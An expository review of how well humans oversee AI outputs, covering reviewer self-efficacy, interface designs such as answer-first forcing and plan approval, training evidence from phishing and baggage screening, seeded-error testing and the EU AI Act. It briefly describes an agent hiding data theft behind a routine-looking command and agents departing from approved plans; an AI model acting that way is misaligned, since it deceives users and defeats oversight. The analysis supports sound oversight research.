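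A short calculation suggests why noticing a disagreement didn't help. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the physician's. If they disagree on a question with two answers, and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

Suppose a physician expects to be right 75% of the time and believes the AI's stated accuracy of 96%. When they disagree, the AI seems 89% likely to be right, so switching to its answer is reasonable. If the physician knew that the AI's accuracy had fallen to 50%, that chance would be only 25%. Answering first shows reviewers where they disagree with the AI, but whether they switch depends on how accurate they believe it is.

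The disagreements may also have produced self-doubt. A physician who trusts the 96% figure will assume that each disagreement is probably their own mistake, and Bandura held that repeated failure lowers self-efficacy. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest, tentatively, that trust in the AI led physicians to question themselves instead of the system. If so, a failing AI can make competent reviewers doubt themselves, and answering first may make that worse by showing them every disagreement.

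Buçinca and colleagues' participants could see the ingredient the AI had overlooked once they looked properly at the plate, but the physicians had to judge heart murmurs, and a faint murmur remains debatable however long one listens. Forcing may work best when a second look settles the matter. Even clear evidence isn't always enough, though. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. Physicians could have learned from the patients' results that the classification was wrong, but they continued to trust it. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the treatment had no effect.

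### Asking about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to plans, the lists of steps that many AI systems show before or alongside their work. In their online experiment, 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

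Participants first judged whether the output was ready to use. One group then answered a question about what the AI had assumed in choosing a step. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". All participants then judged the output again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the seeded errors.

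People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty outputs than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". Answering both questions was no better than answering one. The groups reported similar workloads. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it had the worst results.

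The paper's summary says that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is stronger than these comparisons justify. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that question was associated with about half the odds of accurate feedback compared with clicking "Proceed". The adjusted results also reverse the order of all four groups and make tasks with errors look easier than tasks without them. A model that accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback would produce this pattern, in which case the question helped considerably. Without a corrected analysis, the experiment supports preferring one question over the other, but doesn't show that either is better than none.

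Unlike a bare confirmation step, both questions direct people where to look, as the coping messages in security research did. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, had 63 people try an AI system for literature reviews that would not proceed until the user approved the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes, 35% rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries as high. Those who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust unchecked summaries more. The study measured only opinions, so some of these people may have checked carefully anyway. Even so, a mandatory checkpoint only guarantees a click, and the designer still has to decide what the person must do before clicking.

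### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation can make an output easier to check or make it seem less in need of checking. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer who expected to catch 20% of errors skipped a 5-minute check because it would save them only 4 minutes. If the interface shows the relevant source passage beside each claim, and a check then takes 1 minute, the same reviewer will check even though their self-efficacy has not changed.

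Suppose a reviewer expects to catch 60% of errors and normally checks. The AI adds a fluent paragraph of reasons, and the reviewer assumes that correct outputs are three times as likely as wrong ones to come with reasons this good. Their estimate of the error rate falls from 5% to 1.7%, which makes a check worth 4.1 minutes to them, so they stop checking. If the AI writes equally good reasons for its mistakes, the paragraph is no evidence that the output is correct, and the estimate should have stayed at 5%.

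*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Screening proposals quickly is mentally demanding, and under that load the written rationales made evaluators rely more on the AI.

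Greater reliance would be welcome if the recommendations were good, but Lane and colleagues report signs that the written reasons may have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the AI persuaded evaluators to go against the judgments of an expert panel and pass over promising innovations. An expert panel can be wrong about an untried idea, so the experiment is better evidence that written reasons persuade people than that they cause mistakes. Persuasion is still a problem for oversight, because a reviewer who accepts whatever reasons the AI gives adds little to its verdict.

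Other kinds of explanation have done better. A Microsoft review (2024) of about 50 papers concludes that overreliance falls when explanations focus on verification, when the AI expresses uncertainty in the first person, and when it criticizes its own answer. Similarly, in fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, quotations from sources helped people, while the AI's verdict and reasoning made them rely on it too much. Reviewers can compare a quotation with the output, but checking the AI's reasoning requires the same knowledge as checking its original answer.

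An explanation may not help people notice an omission, even if it contains the evidence. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed every ingredient the AI had recognized. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. People could have found the mistake by comparing the list with the picture, yet only 8% of answers were correct when they saw the explanation immediately. They may have checked whether the listed items were on the plate, which they were, but not whether the list was missing anything. To reveal omissions, an interface could show the parts of the picture that the explanation doesn't cover, or the sections of a document that a summary left out.

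A team can test its explanations by planting errors in some outputs. If an explanation makes checking easier, reviewers will reject more of the bad outputs but no more of the good ones. If it only persuades, they will approve more of both.

### Showing how confident the AI is

Reviewers can use a displayed confidence figure to judge how likely a particular output is to be wrong. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and the reviewer acts on the figure. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain. They did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

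The displayed figure can also change reviewers' confidence in their own judgment, which tends to move toward the AI's confidence, as noted earlier. Li and colleagues found in *As Confidence Aligns* that for most users this shift made self-confidence a worse guide to accuracy, and that such poor calibration was associated with inappropriate reliance on the AI. For example, a labeler may know that they judge about 60% of the hard items correctly. If an AI that displays 90% confidence raises the labeler's own confidence to 75%, they will overestimate their accuracy and perhaps look less carefully.

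Showing a low AI confidence figure could also do harm. Many systems send a case to a person because the AI is unsure of it. If seeing the low figure lowers the reviewer's own confidence, they start the hardest cases with the most self-doubt. Nobody appears to have tested this on reviewers, but it follows from Li and colleagues' result. A designer could avoid the risk by hiding the figure until the reviewer has answered, or by using it only to choose which cases the reviewer sees.

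General information about accuracy did not improve results in Spitzer and Holstein's experiment, and the 96% accuracy figure that physicians had in the heart-sound trial soon became false. Showing those physicians the AI's accuracy on recent cases would have served them better, but someone would first have had to establish the right answers for those cases.

### Letting the system choose the cases

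A system can send a person only some cases instead of helping with every one. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this and measured self-efficacy, which few studies of interfaces do. They trained an AI to classify distorted pictures of things such as bears, boats and airplanes, and to predict which pictures people would classify correctly. The AI passed a picture to a person when it predicted that the person would do better.

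The 196 participants each classified 20 pictures. One group knew that the AI had delegated its pictures to them, a second group got delegated pictures without knowing it, and a third got pictures chosen at random.

| | AI chose, people knew | AI chose, people didn't know | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures classified correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Self-efficacy, from 1 to 7 | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

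The AI would have classified only 60% of the delegated pictures correctly. Together, the person and the AI reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. People felt more capable because the pictures suited them, not because the AI had chosen them, since knowing about the delegation made no difference.

Hemmer and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that higher self-efficacy helped to cause the better performance. Participants rated their self-efficacy after classifying the pictures, so doing well may have made them feel capable. Even if self-efficacy did improve performance, it accounts for only about half a picture of the 3.4-picture improvement, or 14%, by the researchers' own estimates. The easier selection probably accounts for most of the rest.

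The participants also classified pictures themselves and never reviewed the AI's answers. The published figures imply that the AI passed about one picture in six to them and got about a fifth of the others wrong. In oversight work, such a system would give people satisfying cases that they handle well but leave most of the AI's errors in cases they never see.

The way a system chooses which cases to send to reviewers may affect their self-efficacy. In Hemmer and colleagues' study, the AI compared its own chance of handling a case correctly with a person's. A simpler system sends people whatever the AI is unsure of, which may include cases that are equally hard for people. Reviewers who see only those cases could fail often and come to doubt themselves, even though they would do well on ordinary ones. Adding some cases they are likely to get right, including seeded errors of moderate difficulty,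 might prevent this.

Letting people choose when to delegate to an AI also has drawbacks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarizes research by Fügener and colleagues, which found that an AI delegates to people efficiently but people delegate to an AI poorly, because they misjudge what they know. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate (a coefficient of 1.92) and less when they felt confident in themselves (−1.54), so a mistake in either belief can lead them to delegate the wrong cases. The confidence participants reported before the first case did not significantly predict whether they delegated it, but the confidence they formed during the task did predict later delegation. For designers, this suggests that what happens during the task affects delegation more than people's initial self-assessment.

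### Approving a plan or approving each action

An AI agent can ask users to approve each action, or to approve a plan before it starts. Plan review requires fewer decisions, and users are better able to judge plans than individual actions. A developer who can't read a shell script still knows whether they wanted the agent to touch the billing system. They may therefore have low self-efficacy for reviewing commands and high self-efficacy for reviewing plans, with good reason in both cases. Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts, although, as noted earlier, this has several possible explanations.

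A plan doesn't show everything an agent will do. In the opening example, "run the bundle analyzer" would look sensible as a step in a plan, and the data theft would stay hidden in the configuration file. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. If a plan leads to 30 actions and each has a 0.2% chance of doing something harmful that the plan doesn't mention, there is about a 6% chance of at least one harmful action that even a perfect review of the plan would miss.

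There is little direct evidence on whether plan review or action review catches more errors. Ghosh and colleagues kept each draft consistent with its plan, so their experiment did not test whether reviewers notice departures from it. A fair comparison would give reviewers the same agent and the same total time, seed some errors in the plans and others in the actions, and count how many of each kind reviewers caught. Plan review would probably catch more misunderstandings of what the user wanted, and action review more hidden or unplanned effects. A sensible compromise is to have the user approve the plan, then stop the agent only before actions that would be hard to undo.

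### Uniform review and review sorted by stakes

The last design determines how a reviewer's time is divided. This matters more as AI improves, because each remaining error takes longer to find. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spends 5 minutes on each check needs 167 minutes to catch one error if 5% of outputs are wrong, but 833 minutes if 1% are. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research concluding that organizations must also pay people much more for consistent oversight as errors become rare. Wharton's summary of that research recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look.

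The harm an error would do matters as well as its likelihood. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and 5% of them are wrong. Ten of the 100 can't be undone, and a mistake in one of those would waste 2,000 minutes. The other 90 are easy to reverse, and a mistake in one of those would waste 10 minutes. The reviewer has 100 minutes in total and takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error when there is one, so the search formula given earlier applies.

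| | One minute on each of the 100 actions | Ten minutes on each of the 10 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an error in a reviewed action | 18% | 86% |
| Average number of errors caught, out of 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Average loss that remains | 856 minutes | 180 minutes |

Sorted review catches fewer than half as many errors as uniform review but prevents far more harm. A manager who judged reviewers by the number of errors they caught would wrongly choose uniform review. If sorting misclassifies two of the ten irreversible actions as routine, the remaining loss rises to about 352 minutes, still well below the loss under uniform review. Uniform review becomes better only when sorting misclassifies about eight of the ten.

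This example assumes that someone will notice and reverse the routine mistakes. That is plausible for an edit to a file under version control, because the old version survives and a later test may reveal the problem, but sending data outside the company can't be undone. The command `npm run analyze` looks routine, so a system that sorted commands by name would put it in the wrong group. Sorting by what a command can reach, such as outside servers, passwords or a live database, would be safer.

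*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends relaxing review cautiously, by widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and not counting good results with one class as evidence about another. Some actions should always require approval. Jarmak also distinguishes between a review that only records an objection and a gate that stops the action. The gate gives reviewers more reason to keep looking. This is engineering advice drawn from a broad review of research and practice, and a team that adopts it should still measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

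### The designs compared

| Design | What it is meant to change | Evidence on errors caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or clicking to see the AI's answer | The ease of accepting without thought | More errors caught with meals (Buçinca and colleagues); no gain with heart sounds (Schlicker and colleagues) | Extra steps, a more complex interface and perhaps some good suggestions lost |
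| Questions about a plan | Knowledge of where to look | Asking about assumptions beat asking "what if" (Ghosh and colleagues); no clear gain over asking nothing | Time for each plan, but no measured increase in workload |
| Quotations and other evidence | The effort of checking | Better detection in fact-checking (Jain and colleagues), until people improved with practice | Someone has to find the evidence, and it may not reveal omissions |
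| Written reasons | Understanding of the AI's answer | More reliance on the AI, and possibly more good ideas rejected (Lane and colleagues) | Persuasion where the AI is wrong |
| Displayed AI confidence | Belief about the chance of an error | No clear gain over an explanation alone (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less accurate self-confidence for most users (*As Confidence Aligns*) |
| AI chooses the cases | The match between cases and skill | Better classification and higher self-efficacy (Hemmer and colleagues), but no test of reviewing AI outputs | Nobody sees the errors in the cases the AI keeps |
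| Plan review | The number and difficulty of decisions | No direct comparison with reviewing single actions | Hidden and unplanned actions go unnoticed |
| Sorting by stakes and reversibility | Time spent on trivial checks | Calculation only | Small errors get through, as do serious ones that look routine |

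## How training and working conditions affect scrutiny

Reviewers need training to recognize errors and a job that gives them the authority to stop the errors they find. A better interface can make checks faster, but it can't provide that skill or authority.

### What training would have to provide

Bandura considered past success the strongest source of self-efficacy. On that view, reviewers should train mainly by finding errors. Trainees need outputs that contain known errors, with some easy ones at the start because early failures damage confidence the most. They also need to learn soon after each verdict whether it was right, since catching an error won't raise their confidence if they don't know they caught it. Some of the outputs must be correct, or trainees will learn to reject everything.

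Encouragement is cheaper than training, but Bandura thought persuasion had a limited effect on self-efficacy, and reviewers who gain confidence without skill still miss errors. Their confidence can also mislead a manager into dropping a second check.

Measuring confidence alone therefore can't show whether training worked. A trial should also measure detection (the share of errors people catch) and false alarms (the share of good items they reject). In security training, the measured benefit has depended heavily on the outcome chosen. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies. Training improved attitudes, knowledge and other predictors of behavior by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimate for behavior itself was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so training may have had no effect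 on behavior.

### Field trials of phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization. The organization randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked. Trained employees fell for the fake emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% fell for a message about an email password and 31% for one about vacation policy.

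The effect was small partly because few people used the training. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. People who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than trained colleagues who hadn't. With static pages, each additional completed session was associated with about 19% higher odds of failing. Employees chose whether to finish, so these differences may reflect the kind of people who complete training rather than the effect of the training itself.

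An earlier trial found that training increased clicks on fake phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 14,733 employees of one company received eight of these emails over 15 months, and half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, and the other half 3,087 times. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. The page may have raised their trust in the company's defenses more than their belief in their own judgment. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

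Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested whether phishing training works through its content or through the reminder that comes with it. They sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some employees who entered their login details saw a training page, others received only an email warning of consequences, and a control group received neither. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% (about one) of those who saw the page and 1.5% (about two) of those who got the warning. Because the warning also reduced repeated clicking, and most of the employees interviewed hadn't read the training page, Lain and colleagues conclude that the reminder, rather than the content, reduced repeat failures. Neither mandatory training for people who had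 failed twice nor rewards for reporting made a significant difference.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) found no better results from training before the test. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm to a video lecture with a quiz, the same lecture plus interactive exercises, or no training. Each employee then received one fake email. Training had no significant effect on clicks or reports, while click rates rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones. The title is a little too strong, because the trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one Ho and colleagues found. The untrained group had only 462 people, so its click rate is uncertain by almost three percentage points in either direction. The comparison between the two trained groups is more informative because each had about 6,000 people.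 Their results did not clearly differ, so the exercises, which walked people through the suspicious features of sample emails, seem to have added little to the lecture.

A training page might even make the next mistake more likely. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 192,840 fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed the increase. The increase was larger among people who engaged with the page than among those who dismissed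 it, perhaps because they had learned that a mistake had no consequences. The click and the page always came together, and neither was assigned at random, so the estimate depends on statistical adjustments.

These programs provide little of what Bandura thought people needed. They teach only the people who fail, often for just a few seconds, and someone who ignores a fake email never learns that they were right. The trials are therefore a fair test of common workplace training but a poor test of repeated, successful practice. They also measure mainly one kind of mistake, which is trusting a fake email. An employee can pass every phishing test by never opening a link, but a reviewer also has to approve good outputs.

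### Seeded threats in baggage screening

Airport security screeners get practice closer to what a reviewer would need. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of bombs, guns or knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught the threat. Real threats are too rare to provide this feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

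Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Students got no feedback on the ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback to the 250 ordinary ones. For half the students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the block. For the rest, the 50 displays were grouped in the middle of the block, and half contained a T. Students in both groups detected more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so students hadn't simply become readier to report a T.

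Later experiments in the same series suggest that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the seeded ones. This mechanism differs from Bandura's, because a reviewer who has seen more errors could search better without feeling more capable. Reproducing the benefit would also take a lot of seeding, since with the scattered displays, the share containing a target rose from 10% to 25%.

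Seeded items must also look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners inspect images from a large European airport. In about one in six images, the inserted threat looked artificial, for instance because it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found these threats more easily. The airport's recorded miss rate was 11.7%, and Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that it would have been 12.8% without the badly aligned images.

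A team reviewing AI outputs could plant a false figure in a summary or ask a developer to approve a harmful command. The team would have to remove the figure before anyone used the summary, and block the command if the developer approved it. Given Becker and colleagues' results, the team should base planted errors on ones its own AI has made and replace them when the AI changes. Practice on invented citations, for example, may not help reviewers notice that a summary has left out a side effect.

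### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose a team gives a reviewer 50 outputs with seeded errors and 200 that experts have confirmed as correct. The reviewer rejects 30 of the faulty outputs and 10 of the correct ones.

- Detection is 30/50, or 60%.
- The false alarm rate is 10/200, or 5%.

Before the test, the team also asked the reviewer to estimate both numbers. The table shows what different estimates would mean, given the same results.

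| Expected to catch | Expected to reject wrongly | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | Underconfident about both |
| 45 of 50 (90%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | Overconfident about both |
| 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | Right about errors, underconfident about good outputs |
| 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | Wrong about how readily they reject outputs |

The reviewer in the last row is nearly right about their overall ability. Their estimates imply a sensitivity (d′) of 2.1, and their results give 1.9. But they expect to be suspicious and actually approve most outputs, so they need to reject outputs on less evidence, and encouragement wouldn't help them do that.

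Underconfidence can stop a capable reviewer from checking. In the earlier model, 5% of outputs contained a serious error, catching one saved 400 minutes, a check took 5 minutes, and each wrong rejection wasted 40. The reviewer in the first row expects a check to save 8 minutes on average but take 10.7, including time lost to false alarms, so they don't check. With their actual skill, a check would save 12 minutes on average and take 6.9. Showing the reviewer their results would correct their belief without overstating their skill.

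Testing reviewers again after training can show whether their judgment has improved or they have only become more suspicious. Suppose a reviewer's detection rate rises to 80%. If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ rises to 2.5 and the reviewer has improved. If false alarms rise to 20%, d′ falls to 1.7. In 1,000 real outputs with 50 errors, the more suspicious reviewer would catch 10 more errors than before but reject about 142 more good outputs. Using the time estimates above, the extra catches would save 4,000 minutes and the extra rejections would waste 5,700.

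Fifty errors are enough to reveal only large misjudgments. The 95% interval for detection runs from about 46% to 72%, so an estimate of 40% is probably too low, but one of 70% might be right. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends combining results until the sample is large enough, and using many threats that are representative of real ones.

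A short test may also overstate the share of errors a reviewer catches, because one in five of its outputs is faulty and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Spreading the seeded errors through ordinary work would give a more realistic figure. But at one seeded error per 50 outputs, someone who reviews 200 outputs a week would need more than 12 weeks to see 50 seeded errors.

### Showing people how accurate they are

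Researchers have tried similar training on people who receive AI advice. *Are You Really Sure?* describes three experiments with the same kind of income-guessing task that Spitzer and Holstein used. The second experiment, which involved no AI, compared ways of making people's confidence match their accuracy. Some of the 241 participants had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong, some bet on their answers, and some first completed 20 practice cases. The practice group learned the right answer each time and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough.

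Thinking of opposing reasons, getting feedback and betting all made people more accurate than a control group, but only the first two also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The control group had the worst match between confidence and accuracy, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in those two groups did. An employer therefore can't ask reviewers whether they judge themselves accurately and trust the answer.

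The third experiment added an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. The 57 people who had received feedback made better final decisions than the 60 who hadn't. They were less likely to be wrong when the AI was right, but no less likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong, the result that matters most for oversight.

The training seems to have taught people to follow whichever side was more confident. They made fewer errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide and more when it was misleading, such as when the AI was confidently wrong. Training reviewers this way could therefore lead to more errors with an AI that often sounds sure when it is wrong.

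The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the trained group had practiced on 20 more cases with answers. Its members were more accurate even before they saw the AI's suggestion, averaging 78%, slightly better than the AI. Whether practice or confidence produced the gain matters for the theory that self-efficacy drives scrutiny, though not for an employer that wants better decisions. Shaw and Nave's experiment with rewards and feedback leaves the same question open.

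### Quotas and workload

Training can't make up for a lack of time. In the earlier example from Lijo's model, the best checking time was 8.9 minutes, which catches 83% of errors. A quota of 30 outputs an hour leaves 2 minutes for each, enough to catch 33%. Reviewers under that quota who say they can't catch most errors are right, and a confidence course wouldn't give them more time. Spending 8.9 minutes on each of 200 outputs would take about 30 hours, compared with less than 7 at the quota's pace.

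AI can create this pressure by making outputs quick to produce. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on a 2026 industry panel discussion. They describe employees who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite. By their estimate, reviewing used to take about 20% of the total effort and now takes more than 80%. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". If the experts resign, less experienced colleagues who trust the AI more may replace them. This account covers only a few organizations and doesn't measure how often reviewers give up, but it describes people who approve outputs because there is too much to review, not because they doubt themselves.

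In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth describes a larger survey by Boston Consulting Group of 1,488 workers who used AI, in which a high degree of oversight went with 12% more mental fatigue. Some workers described a "fog" and had to step away from the computer. People who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. The survey can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and feel more tired. Hallsworth also warns that a reviewer can have so little to do that their attention drifts. Cutting the workload would help fatigued reviewers but might harm those who already have too little to do.

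### Blame without authority

Employers sometimes hold reviewers responsible for errors that they have little power to stop. The checking model suggests that blame is a poor substitute for authority. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors but thinks only one objection in ten will lead to action, a 5-minute check isn't worthwhile unless they value each prevented error at more than about 1,700 minutes. Blame makes errors worse for the reviewer, so in principle it could raise that value enough to make checking worthwhile. Ensuring that someone acts on objections would also make checking worthwhile, even if the reviewer still valued each prevented error at the original 400 minutes.

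Blame can also change how reviewers handle doubtful outputs. Reviewers have a reason to reject anything unusual if managers punish only missed errors, and to approve it if managers punish only delays. Neither policy improves a reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. Hallsworth adds that people who feel they have no control over the outcome lose motivation and a sense of responsibility, as one would expect from Bandura's distinction between self-doubt and an unresponsive environment.

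### Objections that go unanswered

The 15-month phishing trial offers some evidence on how employees respond when their employer replies to their reports. The company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Some employees were always told the result, while others heard back only if they had reported a harmless email by mistake. Employees who were told when they had caught a malicious email reported more emails than those who were not.

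The comparison wasn't fully random, because the group without confirmation included people who could have received it but had reported only harmless emails. Frequent reporters were more likely to end up in the confirmed group because they had more chances to be right at least once. Confirmation probably encourages people, but the trial may overstate how much.

Reporting didn't slow down over the 15 months, which counts against the idea that people inevitably tire of raising objections. But pressing a button takes seconds, and a reviewer who has to write a page to justify each rejection might give up sooner. A team could follow the company's example by telling reviewers what happened after every rejection. This would support response efficacy, because reviewers would see that their objections have effects, and self-efficacy, because they would see when they were right.

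### Skills that fade

Like Mitchell and colleagues, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that reviewers lose the ability to judge work they no longer do. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article recommends structured practice without AI, just as pilots regularly fly without autopilot, but doesn't measure this loss of skill in reviewers.

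Baggage screening offers indirect evidence. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have found that screeners need recurrent computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection. Screeners look at X-ray images throughout their working lives, so exposure alone evidently isn't enough. It may not be enough either for a human reviewer who approves hundreds of AI outputs a week without learning which were wrong.

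Employers could measure skill loss by repeating the seeded-error test every few months with new items of equal difficulty. With 50 errors in each test, one reviewer's detection rate would have to fall by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Pooling results from ten reviewers would make it possible to detect an average decline of about 6 points. The test should include some work without the AI's answer, because reviewers' scores may stay steady only as long as the AI points to the right place. If reviewers' estimates of their own performance stay high while their scores fall, they have lost skill without losing self-efficacy, and they are unlikely to ask for help.

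### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need.

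The two articles cover several causes of poor scrutiny, including reviewers who lack competence because they are untrained and reviewers who lack authority because their objections have no effect. But neither article specifies how many errors a competent overseer should catch. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) criticized the draft law for demanding effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it or which qualifications overseers need. The final text leaves the same gap. An organization could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and never find out that they miss most errors.

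When the Act became law in 2024, these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member states' governments both backed later dates in spring 2026, so the duties in Articles 14 and 26 probably don't bind anyone yet in December 2026.

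Even when they do, they will cover only some reviewers. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to look for bleeding will usually be overseeing a high-risk system, but a developer who approves a coding agent's commands or a labeler who compares a chatbot's answers usually won't be.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms may do harm. He reviewed these policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. Requiring oversight then gives officials a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because an overseer will check it, and when the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

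Suppose a benefits agency uses a system that wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, and its reviewers catch errors at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers. The reviewers would reduce wrongful refusals to 4.3%. If the agency would have rejected the system without human review, the review requirement has caused almost all of the remaining harm. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the requirement has prevented a little harm. Green's argument therefore depends on what officials would do without the reassurance of human review, which is hard to observe.

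Laux accepts that overseers are fallible, though he notes that researchers still dispute some of the evidence on their biases. Like Green, he thinks the remedy depends on how institutions organize oversight. He proposes building distrust of overseers into the rules, much as democracies limit the power of elected officials. His principles include justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, accountability and transparency. He also separates people who can change a decision before it takes effect from those who audit and correct it afterwards, since the two may need different skills and incentives. He acknowledges that none of this would guarantee a safe system.

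Distrust could also undermine the reviewers it is meant to improve. A reviewer who knows that a committee will check every verdict may try less hard, or may reasonably conclude that the employer doesn't value their judgment. Laux's proposal is mainly about public institutions, and it doesn't settle how much checking of reviewers is worthwhile.

Another reply is that people sometimes do better than the AI. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. Green's conclusion seems too broad for cases like that, where an organization has tested its reviewers on the kind of error it expects them to catch, but it is much stronger where an organization cites human review as a safeguard without having tested it. Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit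 it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. Tests with seeded errors could provide part of that evidence. If reviewers caught few of the errors, the agency would have to justify the system without counting human review as a safeguard.
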